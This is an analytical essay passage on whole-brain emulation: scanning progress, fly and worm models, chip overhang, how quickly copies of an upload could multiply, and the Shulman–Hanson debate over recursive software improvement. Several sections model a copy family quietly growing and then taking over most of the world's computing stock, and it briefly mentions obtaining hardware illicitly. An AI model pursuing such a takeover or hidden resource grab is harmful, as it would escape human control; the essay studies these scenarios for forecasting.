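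The company Eon claims one of the fastest scanning rates at synaptic resolution. According to Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, its microscopes have scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and now cover about one cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, a mouse brain would take more than 35 years and a human brain 100,000. Eon says it is accelerating, which it would need to do to finish either in a reasonable time. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that technicians can fix a brain chemically and then image it for as long as they like, so the scan is physically possible, though it needs money, factories and time.

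### The worm and the fly

Brute force may not be enough to solve the neuroscience, and the best evidence for that is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and a modern graphics processor could run a model of it, but nobody has built a faithful emulation.

Randi and colleagues found part of the reason when they activated worm neurons directly and measured the response across 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the anatomy, because some travel outside the synapses. This is stronger evidence than the correlated activity Bentley described at the Oxfordshire meeting, since the experimenters caused the signals. Electron microscopes also show a cell's shape but little of its chemistry, so some of what looks like missing neuroscience is information the scan didn't record.

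The problem is worse in humans. A surgeon's probe can record about a hundred human neurons at a time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible. Modellers will have to infer how each cell behaves from its structure and molecules, using rules learned from animals. Holler and colleagues found one such rule in the mouse cortex, where the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But nobody has shown that such rules are enough to rebuild a whole brain.

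The best argument for optimism comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons from the complete wiring diagram. They gave each connection a strength based on its synapse count and marked it as excitatory or inhibitory according to the likely neurotransmitter. Then they switched on the model's taste neurons or the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae and watched what followed. Although they had tuned only one number, which scaled all the synapses together, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments were right.

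Eon, where Shiu now works, presents a version of this model in a simulated body as "the first digital animal". The company says on its website that it has brought back the brain of a fly that lived a real life, and that the simulated fly walks, navigates, grooms and feeds without hand-coded behaviour or machine learning. On the same page, it uses the 91 per cent figure for how closely the model matches the real fly's neural responses.

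That reading of the number is generous, and calling the model an upload of a fly is premature. The 164 predictions mainly concerned feeding and grooming circuits, in a model without a body, so the score doesn't cover walking or navigation. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated. The model also has no gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and almost none of the slower chemical signals that change a fly's state. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet simulated a fly brain in which all the neurons show even their normal resting activity. None of the tests measured whether the model had kept anything the original fly had learned, and an upload would have to pass such a test.

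In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, reported that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human in a few decades. These estimates are informed but not independent, because they come from people close to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, one of whose authors works at the institute. The project's leader, Maximilian Schons, writes on the report's web page that the work persuaded him that human-scale emulation is plausible within his lifetime. Experts with no stake in the answer are hard to find in a field of 500 people. Sandberg and Hanson, for example, are advisers to Eon.

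### What the order implies for overhang

Neuroscience and scanning now look more likely than computing to come last, and each may well cause the delay in turn. Nobody is going to spend hundreds of billions of dollars scanning a person before the models work in a mouse, so neuroscience will probably determine when the big scanning effort begins. Scanning will then take years to finish, and chip companies will keep selling to AI firms throughout both stages.

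Suppose this takes twenty years and annual spending on chips stays flat. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, the processing speed of the world's stock grows about 2,900-fold. Suppose also that memory grows 540-fold, as it did between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan. Starting from the mid-2026 stock, the hardware could then run about 135,000 spiking uploads, limited by memory, or about 17,000 electrophysiological ones, limited by speed. If an upload needed the metabolic level of detail, the hardware could run only 17. In that case, computing would be close to the last technology to arrive, and the first upload would have little spare hardware to expand into.

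These numbers depend on two trends holding for twenty years, and either could fail. But even if the numbers are far off, a substantial overhang now seems likely unless an upload needs a level of detail near the top of the range experts consider plausible.

If scanning is the last technology to arrive, it also matters who gets scanned. Sandberg points out that if few brains are scanned, those few may become the templates for a great many uploads. If one scan takes a decade and an industrial plant, copies of the first person scanned would face little competition from copies of other people, even if several companies held the data.

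### How much warning there would be

Sandberg argues that the order also affects how much warning the world gets. If computing comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone will be able to see that emulating a human only requires a bigger machine. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may come suddenly, perhaps after so many disappointing years that nobody is paying attention.

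In the first case, the warning could be long. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If the cost of emulation rises in proportion, and computing performance per dollar grows 49 per cent a year, a project with a fixed budget would need about 18 years to get from a mouse to a human, or 33 years from a fly. But the budget is unlikely to stay fixed. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a working mouse emulation to set off massive investment in human ones, and a hundredfold increase in funding would cut the 18 years to about six.

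The sudden case is less likely than it sounds, because it requires a complete human scan to exist already. Without one, a discovery about neurons would first lead to better emulations of a worm, fly or mouse, and scanning a human brain would still take years. That scanning would be hard to hide, because it would require thousands of microscopes and enough storage for the brain's raw images, which would take up more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

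If brain scanning becomes cheap early, there is a real danger that the first uploaded mind will come as a surprise. Hospitals or enthusiasts might store scans of human brains that nobody can run, while emulations of mammals keep failing because the models leave out one ingredient, such as a chemical signal. Whoever found that ingredient could apply it to the stored scans within months. By then, the world might have spent another twenty years improving and producing chips, and most governments would have learned from the long run of failures to ignore the subject.

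## How fast the first upload could multiply

To run a second upload, the owner of the first has to copy a file and find a machine to run it on. Copying the file would take hours or days. Finding machines for many copies could take weeks to decades, depending on how many chips each upload needs and whether the owner buys them, rents them or gets them from a government.

### Copying the file

Suppose the file is 10^15 bytes, or 1,000 terabytes, which lies between the Oxford roadmap's memory estimates for a coarse population model and a spiking network. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second would deliver those 8 × 10^15 bits in 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. According to Globus' *Argonne researchers move 1 PB of data from Chicago to Dallas*, a team from Argonne National Laboratory has already used a faster link to send this much data between the two cities in under six hours, at four times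 the rate it had reached two years earlier.

Each finished copy can itself be copied. If every machine that held the file sent it on to one more machine, the number of copies would double every 22 hours and pass a million after twenty doublings, in less than three weeks. A data centre could be faster, because a machine can forward the beginning of a file while the rest is still arriving. A spiking network of 10,000 terabytes would take about nine days to copy over the same link, far less time than it takes to build a data centre.

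### When a copy pays for itself

Hanson's contract lawyer lets a lender pay for copies of her, who repay the loan from their future wages. More generally, somebody will keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than it costs to run. Most uploads may hate the idea, but Hanson points out that a few willing ones are enough, unless those few conspire to keep wages high or somebody stops them by force. They don't need to know the trade already, because lenders will fund copies who intend to learn it if the job pays enough to cover the cost of training too.

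On rented hardware, the rule becomes a simple inequality. Say an upload earns a wage w for each hour of work, needs n chips, and pays a rent r for each chip-hour. A copy then pays its way if

w > n × r.

At a wage of $60 and a rent of $2, an upload pays its way only if it needs fewer than 30 chips.

Running the upload faster doesn't change this. At ten times normal speed it needs ten times the chips but also does ten times the work, and Hanson's wages pay for output rather than time. Idle hours do reduce the number of chips it can afford. An upload that works 2,000 hours a year, like a human employee, but occupies its chips for all 8,760 earns less than $14 for each hour it rents them, enough for only six chips. Its owner would do better to save its state and give up the chips between jobs.

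Two dollars an hour was a little low for chip rent in the autumn of 2026. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the rent of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October customers were paying $2.74 on a different index, although the median advertised price was $3.53. An upload that earned $60 an hour and needed 20 chips would have made money in August, lost money in September and, if the two indexes are comparable, made money again in October.

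Copying also changes both prices, because each new copy adds to the demand for chips and the supply of labour. If an upload needs ten chips and each rents for $2 an hour, a copy costs $20 an hour to run and earns $60, so its owner wants more of them. If the wage stays at $60, copying stops once bidding has pushed the rent to $6. If the wage falls to $30, copying stops at a rent of $3, which is less than an H100 cost to rent in September.

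Whether rents rise or wages fall depends on whether chips or work is scarcer. In a 1994 essay, Hanson expects the adjustment to come mostly through lower wages, because factories keep making new hardware for the copies. His growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives a similar result for machines in general. In the model, computers first complement human workers and raise their wages, then replace them, after which wages can fall as fast as computer prices. But if chips were as scarce as they are in 2026, rents would probably rise first, and much of the gain from copying would go to whoever already owned the chips.

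The wage of $60 an hour also depends on there being no cheaper way to do the same work. Hanson's essay assumes that nobody has built human-level AI before uploads arrive. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a 2026 essay, considers what would happen if somebody had. If one H100-equivalent could run an AI system as good as a human software engineer, at current pay that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, fifteen times the spot price at the time. The essay doubts the objection that ten million extra engineers would make each one less valuable. At that rent, about $28.50 an hour, an upload earning $60 an hour could afford two chips. Anyone whose upload needed ten would have to find it much better-paid work or switch it off.

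Even ten chips is a very low estimate of what an upload would need. The roadmap's coarsest brain model would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, which would cost $2,500 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. A ten-chip upload is realistic only if engineers greatly ease the memory limit.

### Buying chips with the copies' earnings

Suppose a project already runs 1,000 copies and spends everything they earn on more hardware. Each new copy needs ten chips at $30,000 apiece, or $300,000 in total. Each copy works 8,000 paid hours a year at $60 an hour and earns $480,000. If we ignore electricity and all other costs, a copy earns the price of another in seven and a half months. Because the new copies also start earning at once, the population grows at a continuous rate of 480,000 / 300,000 = 1.6 a year. It therefore doubles every ln(2) / 1.6 = 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months.

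Going from 1,000 copies to 2 million takes 11 doublings, or nearly five years. By then the copies run on 20 million chips, roughly as many H100-equivalents as manufacturers had sold in total by the end of 2025, and the project has spent about $600 billion.

The doubling time is proportional to the number of chips each upload needs, so uncertainty about how much computing a brain requires makes the doubling time equally uncertain. The table uses the same wage, hours and chip price throughout, and all its figures are illustrative.

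| Chips per upload | Highest rent a copy can pay (per chip-hour) | Doubling time | From 1,000 to 2 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 16 days | 6 months |
| 10 | $6 | 5.2 months | 4.8 years |
| 30 | $2 | 16 months | 14 years |
| 100 | $0.60 | 4.3 years | 48 years |
| 1,250 | $0.05 | 54 years | 600 years |

The last row covers the roadmap's coarsest brain model running on today's H100s. Copying such an upload would be profitable only if each copy could do work worth thousands of dollars an hour.

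The estimate leaves out electricity, but that cost is small. Ten H100s with their servers and cooling might draw 14 kilowatts, which would take $1.40 of the $60 hourly wage at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The estimate also leaves out servers, networks and buildings, which matter more. If they double the cost of installing each chip, the doubling time rises to more than ten months and reaching 2 million copies takes over nine years.

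In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson pointed out that using something yourself costs you whatever other people would have paid for it. At the rent of early September 2026, ten chips would bring in about $260,000 from ordinary customers over 8,000 hours. The owner could therefore have made more than half of what a copy earns in this example without any uploads.

### Borrowing and renting

The project would not have to wait for its copies' earnings. Miller argued in the same debate that a firm expected to make a long-term profit could raise all the money it wanted on capital markets. Shulman agreed, as long as lenders trusted that courts would enforce their contracts and that no government would seize the firm.

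Companies can already borrow very large sums to buy chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that Elon Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its AI data centres. If an upload project borrowed that much and spent it all on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 1.3 million, enough to run 133,000 uploads at ten chips each. The project would then skip the first seven of the 11 doublings. The remaining four would take about 20 months, ignoring loan repayments.

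Renting avoids the $300,000. If a copy costs $20 an hour to rent and earns $60, its earnings each month cover the next month's rent for itself and two more copies. If every hour is paid and the rent stays at $20, the number of copies triples each month, and 1,000 copies become 2 million in seven months. If the rent is $30, the number doubles each month, and reaching 2 million takes eleven months.

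Miller expected the first upload to run on rented computers and estimated that $300 million would rent roughly $3 billion worth of off-peak hardware for a thousand hours. The ratio was similar in September 2026. At that month's rent, and with H100s at $30,000 each, the same money would rent about $2.7 billion worth of them for a thousand hours, though a group would have had trouble finding that many free.

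The weak point of the renting example is its assumption that the price stays steady. Google is reportedly paying $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, which *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* puts at roughly twice the spot price. If a company as rich as Google pays that large a premium to get many chips at once, an upload project that needed 20 million would be in a much worse position. Its own bidding might raise the price enough to end the boom well before the seven months were up.

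### If a government assigns the hardware

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman suggests that a state can avoid the bidding by handing over the nation's server farms. He reasons that this would allow "many millions of copies" to run at normal speed immediately, because an emulation already costs less to run than a highly paid human earns.

Even if uploads were cheaper to employ than people, the United States might have enough chips to run relatively few of them. If it held 72 per cent of the world's mid-2026 stock, it had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. At ten chips per upload, that stock could run 2.2 million copies. At 30 chips, the most that a $60 hourly wage can cover when each chip rents for $2 an hour, it could run about 740,000. If the government wanted only the most expensive specialists, worth $250 an hour, an upload could use up to 125 chips and cost no more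 than its human equivalent, but at 125 chips each the stock could run fewer than 180,000. These are large workforces for a research project, but Shulman's many millions of copies would require either much more hardware or uploads that need far fewer chips.

His claim about speed is easier to accept. Engineers would have to stop the jobs running on the chips, adapt the upload's software to several makers' designs and load the files. With preparation, that might take weeks, though legal challenges from the companies could stretch it to months. Either way, a government could gain in one step the computing power that a firm would need years to buy with its own earnings.

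Writers on the subject have also raised the possibility that a project might obtain hardware by illicit means.

### Waiting for chips

A firm without government backing has to find chips that nobody else has booked. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that, based on contracts already signed, OpenAI and Anthropic would take as much as 40 to 50 per cent of the compute added the following year. The firm might still be able to run uploads on booked chips, since customers can often sublet capacity if they are offered enough, but an AI company might refuse to supply a competitor at any price.

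Sometimes money isn't enough to secure hardware. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*, annual leases on H100 machines in eastern China usually cost 75,000 to 85,000 yuan a month in September 2026, but a customer who offered 100,000 for a short lease couldn't find a machine. This shortage arose without any uploads bidding. Asianet Newsable cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that the rent of an H200 had risen 160 per cent since January.

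The world's stock of chips keeps growing, but other people buy most of the new ones. The project in the purchase example doubles its hardware every 5.2 months, while the world's stock, growing 2.6-fold a year, doubles about every nine months. Because the project starts with only 10,000 chips, its faster growth would still leave it with a small share of the stock. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year for the 4.8 years it takes to reach 2 million copies, it would come to about 3 billion H100-equivalents, and the copies would have less than 1 per cent of them. If the stock grew by only 50 per cent a year, the copies would have about 9 per cent.

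In one respect, this understates how fast the copies could multiply, because chips also get cheaper. If a dollar buys 49 per cent more processing power each year, as it recently has for AI chips, and wages stay at $60, there would be 2 million copies after about two years and eight months. They would then have 5 per cent of the computing stock, assuming it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. On the same assumptions, they would have all of it eight months later.

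Those last eight months can't happen as described, because the project would have to buy chips faster than anyone makes them and persuade every other owner to sell. The wage would also have to hold up as 76 million uploads joined the workforce, each working four times a human employee's hours, the equivalent of about 300 million full-time workers in total. But the calculation shows why a first-takes-all outcome is hard to rule out from early growth rates, since a copy family could look insignificant for years and then take over quickly if wages held.

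Once the copies had most of the existing chips, they could multiply only as fast as factories made more. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman considers AI that does a top professional's work on 20 watts, the power the brain uses. One cent of electricity would then buy advice or research that now costs hundreds of dollars, so he expects extraordinary demand for chips and a scramble to manufacture them. Manufacturers can't raise output quickly, though, because they need very specialised machines. In another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel names ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing equipment, as the main constraint on AI computing by 2030.

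*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on what American industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods. Allowing for construction delays, such an economy could double in about a year if it reinvested nearly everything, or in about two years with moderate saving. If the number of uploads doubled every year, it would grow from 2 million to 2 billion in ten years.

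Hanson expects much faster growth. In *The Age of Em* he adopts a doubling time of one month for the whole upload economy, and in *Researcher Returns Diminish* he attributes a big part of the growth to physically producing more uploads. His main argument, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a 2016 Econlib review of the book, starts from the fact that some 3D printers can make about half their own parts in three days. If other machines made the remaining half as quickly, a printer could reproduce itself in a week. If that half took ten times as long, it could do so in five weeks. Hanson also argues from history that if the next era speeds up growth by about as much as farming and industry did, the economy will double every one to four weeks.

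Caplan finds neither argument convincing. He lists zoning, regulation, scarce natural resources and tasks that still need slow humans, and says he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the present rate of economic growth. His figure rests mostly on a general distrust of fantastic claims, which is reasonable but doesn't help us decide whether the doubling time is a year or twenty. The printer is still a poor guide for uploads, because it can't print its own electronics and uploads mainly need advanced chips, which come from some of the most complicated factories ever built. The input-output estimate at least includes the industries that supply those factories, so a doubling time of a year or two is a better assumption for the period after the existing hardware runs out.

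### Finding work for the copies

Two million uploads working 8,000 hours a year would do as much work as 8 million full-time employees. If all of them were copies of one contract lawyer, they would do about six times as much work as all the lawyers in the United States. Legal fees would collapse long before there were that many copies, and the owner would have to put copies into other jobs.

Hanson gives several reasons why this would take time. In the 2008 debate he wrote that it "might take months or years" to get regulatory approval and learn how to sell upload labour, and that people would then have to reorganise their working lives around it. His 1994 essay adds that a fast upload could get through the textbooks for a new job quickly, but people learn most of a job by working alongside colleagues. Those colleagues would at first be humans working at human speed, so the extra hardware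 for a faster upload might not be worth its cost. Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), a summary of a later talk, reports his suggestion that the whole transition would take less than a decade.

Shulman replied in 2008 that a project selling games, books and music needn't wait for approval, because digital products cross borders freely. The project could keep its uploads on its own computers and buy an existing company to run the website without mentioning them. As running costs fell, the uploads could also sell services by phone. Customers wouldn't have to accept uploads as colleagues, and the uploads' data wouldn't have to enter a country where somebody might steal it.

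This could work for the early doublings. A thousand copies at $60 an hour would have to bring in $480 million a year, which a few very successful games might do. The same approach could hardly support 2 million copies, who would need $960 billion a year, more than the world spends on recorded music, video games and books together. The project would have to move into ordinary professional work, where clients want to know who they are hiring and regulators require licences for lawyers, doctors and accountants. By that stage, the games company's large chip purchases would probably also have raised questions.

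Jobs that need a body would take longer still. Hanson thought an upload could write novels or do mathematics with only crude artificial hands and eyes, and that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will expand physical production in a similar order, first by directing human workers and only later by running factories full of robots. Uploads could follow the same course, with a few thousand of them planning data centres and directing human crews, but the crews would still pour concrete and lay cables at human speed.

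## Whether copied researchers could pull ahead by improving the software

A project that struggled to find customers for its copies could employ the copies itself. Its engineers would know the upload software and its inefficiencies better than anyone. If copies of those engineers made the software more efficient, the same chips could run more copies, and the larger staff could improve the software again. The project might then pull far ahead of its rivals without buying more chips.

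### Replacing the staff with copies

Shulman made this argument in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, replying to Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008). Suppose an engineer costs the project $300 an hour and a chip rents for $3 an hour. Once an upload of her runs at normal speed on fewer than 100 chips, a copy is cheaper than she is. It's also better than a new recruit, because it already knows the project's design. To add a skill, the project has to train only one upload. From then on, hardware rather than the supply of experts limits the research.

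Shulman then argues that there must still be progress left to make. A few thousand people, some of them mediocre, have just brought the cost of running an upload down to the level of a salary, and they were presumably still making improvements when it reached that level. With a large share of the available hardware, the project could replace them with a workforce hundreds or thousands of times larger, copied only from its best people. Every gain in efficiency would let it run more copies. Finally, he assumes that the project can get the hardware, either from a government or by its own efforts.

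Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling uploads would make the project rich, but anyone rich can pay for research, and the project gives up the wage each copy could earn elsewhere when it keeps that copy for its own work. Shulman answered that rivals couldn't buy the same research, because only the first project would know how to make an upload cheap enough to employ. For each dollar, a rival would get 12 seconds of work from a human engineer paid $300 an hour, while the leader would get two minutes from a copy if each copy needs ten chips.

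Shulman's answer works only while the project keeps its copies to itself, since rivals could hire any that it rented out. He expected even a project that cared only about profit to wait a while before putting the technology on the market, because doing so would risk leaking the design, and competition would then reduce its profits.

### Solving Shulman's equation

Shulman describes the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has, which he holds fixed in the short run. The efficiency level, e, is the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. The project therefore has h × e researchers, each adding one researcher-year per year:

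ds/dt = h × e(s).

He didn't solve the equation, and one reader of the blog asked if somebody could explain the passage with more of them. The simplest approach is to assume that e is proportional to s^a, where a measures how well research pays. Doubling the accumulated research then multiplies efficiency by 2^a. If s0 is the stock of knowledge when the copies start work and g is its growth rate at that moment, there are three cases:

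- If a is below 1, s = s0 × [1 + (1 − a)gt]^(1/(1 − a)). Growth never stops, but it keeps slowing. At a = 1/2, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.
- If a equals 1, s = s0 × exp(gt), and every doubling takes the same time.
- If a is above 1, s = s0 / [1 − (a − 1)gt]^(1/(a − 1)). Each doubling is faster than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at t = 1/((a − 1)g). At a = 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out has to take over first.

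Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave names to three similar outcomes for AI: a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion.

Shulman claimed that a project with much less hardware than steady doubling requires would slow to a crawl, while one with ten times as much would get "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". His equation doesn't support this. The growth rate g is proportional to the amount of hardware h and appears in the solutions only multiplied by time, so ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner. A doubling that would have taken five years takes six months, which could look like an explosion to rivals. But if each doubling was taking longer than the last, that would still be true with ten times the hardware.

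Growth would have a hardware threshold only if a project kept losing knowledge. Yudkowsky compares the threshold to that of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each added layer of uranium gave a neutron more chances to hit another atom before escaping, and at the 57th layer the reaction could sustain itself. If a fixed share of a project's knowledge disappeared every year, steady growth would likewise require a minimum amount of hardware. Human projects lose knowledge when people forget or leave, but a project that can save and restore copies of its engineers should lose much less.

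### A million copies in place of a thousand engineers

Much depends on a, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 human engineers would take ten years, or 10,000 researcher-years, to double the software's efficiency, and the project has hardware for a million copies. With the mid-2026 stock of AI chips, the project would have to control every chip in the world and run each upload on about 31 of them. After another decade or two of chip production, a million copies might need only a small share of the world's chips.

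If a million copies do a thousand times as much research as 1,000 people, the doubling takes 3.65 days. But research rarely divides that well. If output grows only with the square root of headcount, a thousand times as many researchers produce about 32 times as much, and the doubling takes nearly four months.

The later doublings differ far more. The table gives the time the copies would need for a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, with the workforce growing as the software improves. In every row, 1,000 people would need ten years for the first doubling.

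| a | No loss from working in parallel | Output grows with the square root of headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.8 years | 4,600 years |
| 1 | 25 days | 20 years |
| 2 | 8.5 days | 2.6 years |

Losses from working in parallel also move the boundary between the three cases. With the square root, growth accelerates only if a is above 2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation for AI research and combines both effects in one number, r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. For an upload project, r equals a times the exponent on headcount, which is 1 without losses and 1/2 with the square root.

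Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's efforts. Copies may be especially prone to this, since a million copies of one engineer will probably have many of the same ideas. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that the usual forecasts, which infer the strength of the feedback from past growth, leave out limits on parallel work. No research field has grown its staff a thousandfold overnight, so past growth provides little evidence about the effects of such a jump.

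However, an upload project could avoid most of the problem by using the same hardware to run 1,000 uploads at a thousand times normal speed. That team would be no larger than the human one and would do its ten years of work in the same 3.65 days. Each upload would need about 31,000 closely linked chips, and at that speed the chips would have to be in one building because of signal delays. If engineers can build such a machine, the table's first column is a reasonable guide to work that consists entirely of thinking and programming.

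### Experiments that take time

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg doubts that extra staff speed up research much. Running uploads faster avoids that objection, but it doesn't always solve the other problem he raises, that the next step often has to wait for the results of an experiment.

Many of this project's experiments would run as software. An engineer would simplify part of the model, run the modified upload and check that it was still sane and still the same person. Some damage might appear slowly. Yudkowsky warned in the 2008 debate of uploads who had seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". At a thousand times normal speed, a year-long test would take under nine hours, although it would occupy hardware that could otherwise run researchers. The tests could also harm the people being copied. Hanson's plan was to cut corners and see who stayed sane,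 which Yudkowsky called torture and murder. Hanson replied that an upload could volunteer, or experiment on itself.

Experiments on living tissue can't run any faster. If the engineers didn't know whether they could safely leave out a certain chemical signal, they might have to study it in animals. Thorstad (2024) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. If a tenth of the ten-year programme in the example were laboratory work, the first doubling would take at least a year, however many copies the project ran.

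*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a related obstacle for AI, where tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest of the research. Uploads would have an advantage, because a copy of an engineer can do all of her desk work from the first day. The project would still need people or good robots for laboratory work.

### When the easy gains run out

Hanson expected "several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to be found easily at first", but thought further gains would soon become hard to find and would come mostly from many small improvements. In the model, a would start high and then fall. Yudkowsky thought even the early gains would be difficult without understanding how the brain's own software works. Hanson answered that the first upload would probably be far more detailed than it needed to be, so much of that detail could be cut.

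The timing of those easy gains matters as much as their size. Shulman infers from the human staff's recent progress that plenty remains for the copies, but the staff may already have used the best ideas. How much they leave depends on which technology arrives last. If computing arrives last, the first upload might cost a billion dollars a year to run, and human engineers would have to make it hundreds of times cheaper before a copy cost less than they do. Falling chip prices would provide some of that reduction, but the copies would probably be left with the harder problems. If neuroscience or scanning arrives last and there is a large overhang, the first upload might be cheap enough to employ on its first day, while its code was still inefficient. The overhang would then give the first project both more researchers and easier problems for them to solve.

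Thorstad, a philosopher, makes the fullest case that such growth fades. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, which leaves fish that are harder for everyone to catch, including better anglers. In the United States, the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad grants that the first improvements to uploads might come quickly, for example by modelling neurons more coarsely, but sees no reason to think rapid improvement would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence.

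The chip example supports his case less than it seems to. By his own count, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion, as the number of uploaded researchers would grow with efficiency, it would have risen by vastly more than 18 times, and progress would have sped up despite the falling yield per researcher. The comparison is too favorable to Shulman, though, because chip researchers also got new factories and better equipment, whereas his project would have fixed hardware.

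Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. That is a good reason to doubt that more computing power would make each upload much cleverer, but it doesn't affect how many uploads the project could run, since doubling efficiency by definition doubles the number of researchers. He is also arguing against growth that continues until machines far surpass us, and a first-takes-all outcome could require much less. If efficiency rose a thousandfold and then stopped rising, the project could still run a billion copies instead of a million. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder work that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

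Nobody has measured returns to research on uploads, so the nearest evidence comes from AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI systems did the research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the 90 per cent intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1. The estimates also imply, on average, that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. That is hard to believe of researchers alone, and it may reflect the large growth in their computing power over the same period. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI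 firms for 2014 to 2024 to test whether extra research labour can make up for limited compute. In their main model it can, but compute may remain the limit if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest AI models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report "almost no evidence" on how strongly research effort responds to better AI, which is a key part of the feedback. These results make accelerating growth plausible for an upload project, but they don't establish whether its a would be above or below 1.

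### The least compute an upload can use

Even the best engineers could not reduce an upload's computing needs below some minimum. If the first upload used 10^18 FLOP/s and the minimum were 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's tasks, the copies could make the software only ten times more efficient. If the minimum were 10^15, they could reach the thousandfold gain in the table. Shulman himself, commenting on Hanson's post, wrote of the copies finding "another order of magnitude of efficiency or so".

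Memory separately limits the number of copies. If the chips' memory was already full and engineers could shrink a spiking upload only from 10,000 terabytes to 100, they could run at most 100 times as many copies, even if each copy needed a thousand times less arithmetic.

If the first upload runs inefficiently, its software has more room for improvement, but a given stock of hardware can run fewer copies to work on it. Judged by processing speed alone, the world's AI chips in mid-2026 could have run 60,000 uploads at 10^18 FLOP/s each, or six at 10^22. If better software could cut the requirement to a minimum of 10^15, a project starting from either level could eventually run 60 million on the same chips. But the project that started with six would have to rely mainly on its human staff at first, even if it had every AI chip in the world.

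A minimum also makes it matter less whether growth is steady or accelerating. In the example without parallel losses, a thousandfold gain takes 25 days at a = 1 and 8.5 days at a = 2. In both cases, a rival arriving a year later would find the leader at the same limit. At a = 1/2, the leader would still be years from that limit. Once the software reaches its limit, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the hardware.

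The copies could try to get past the limit by building an AI that doesn't imitate a brain. Shulman asked Hanson whether uploads could really fail at this if they did a hundred years of study in eight hours, then split into a million copies that worked for a month at a thousand times human speed. Hanson, who had worked in AI, expected the remaining problems to be "very hard to crack". The million copies would also need as much computing power as a billion uploads at normal speed. That is about 17 times what the world's AI chips could supply in mid-2026, even if an upload at normal speed needed only 10^15 FLOP/s.

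If someone builds such an AI before the first upload works, the upload project loses much of its advantage, because its rivals can use AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI took no more computation to run than present systems. If each upload needs 31 chips, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run only about 55,000 uploads.

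## Whether the copies would act together and who would own the gains

A million copies of one engineer will act as a single competitor only if they work for the same ends. If she was selfish, each copy will want the next available machine for herself. In the 2008 debate, Shulman proposed solving this problem by regularly resetting the copies to a saved state, and he developed the argument fully in his 2010 paper.

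### Copies that accept replacement

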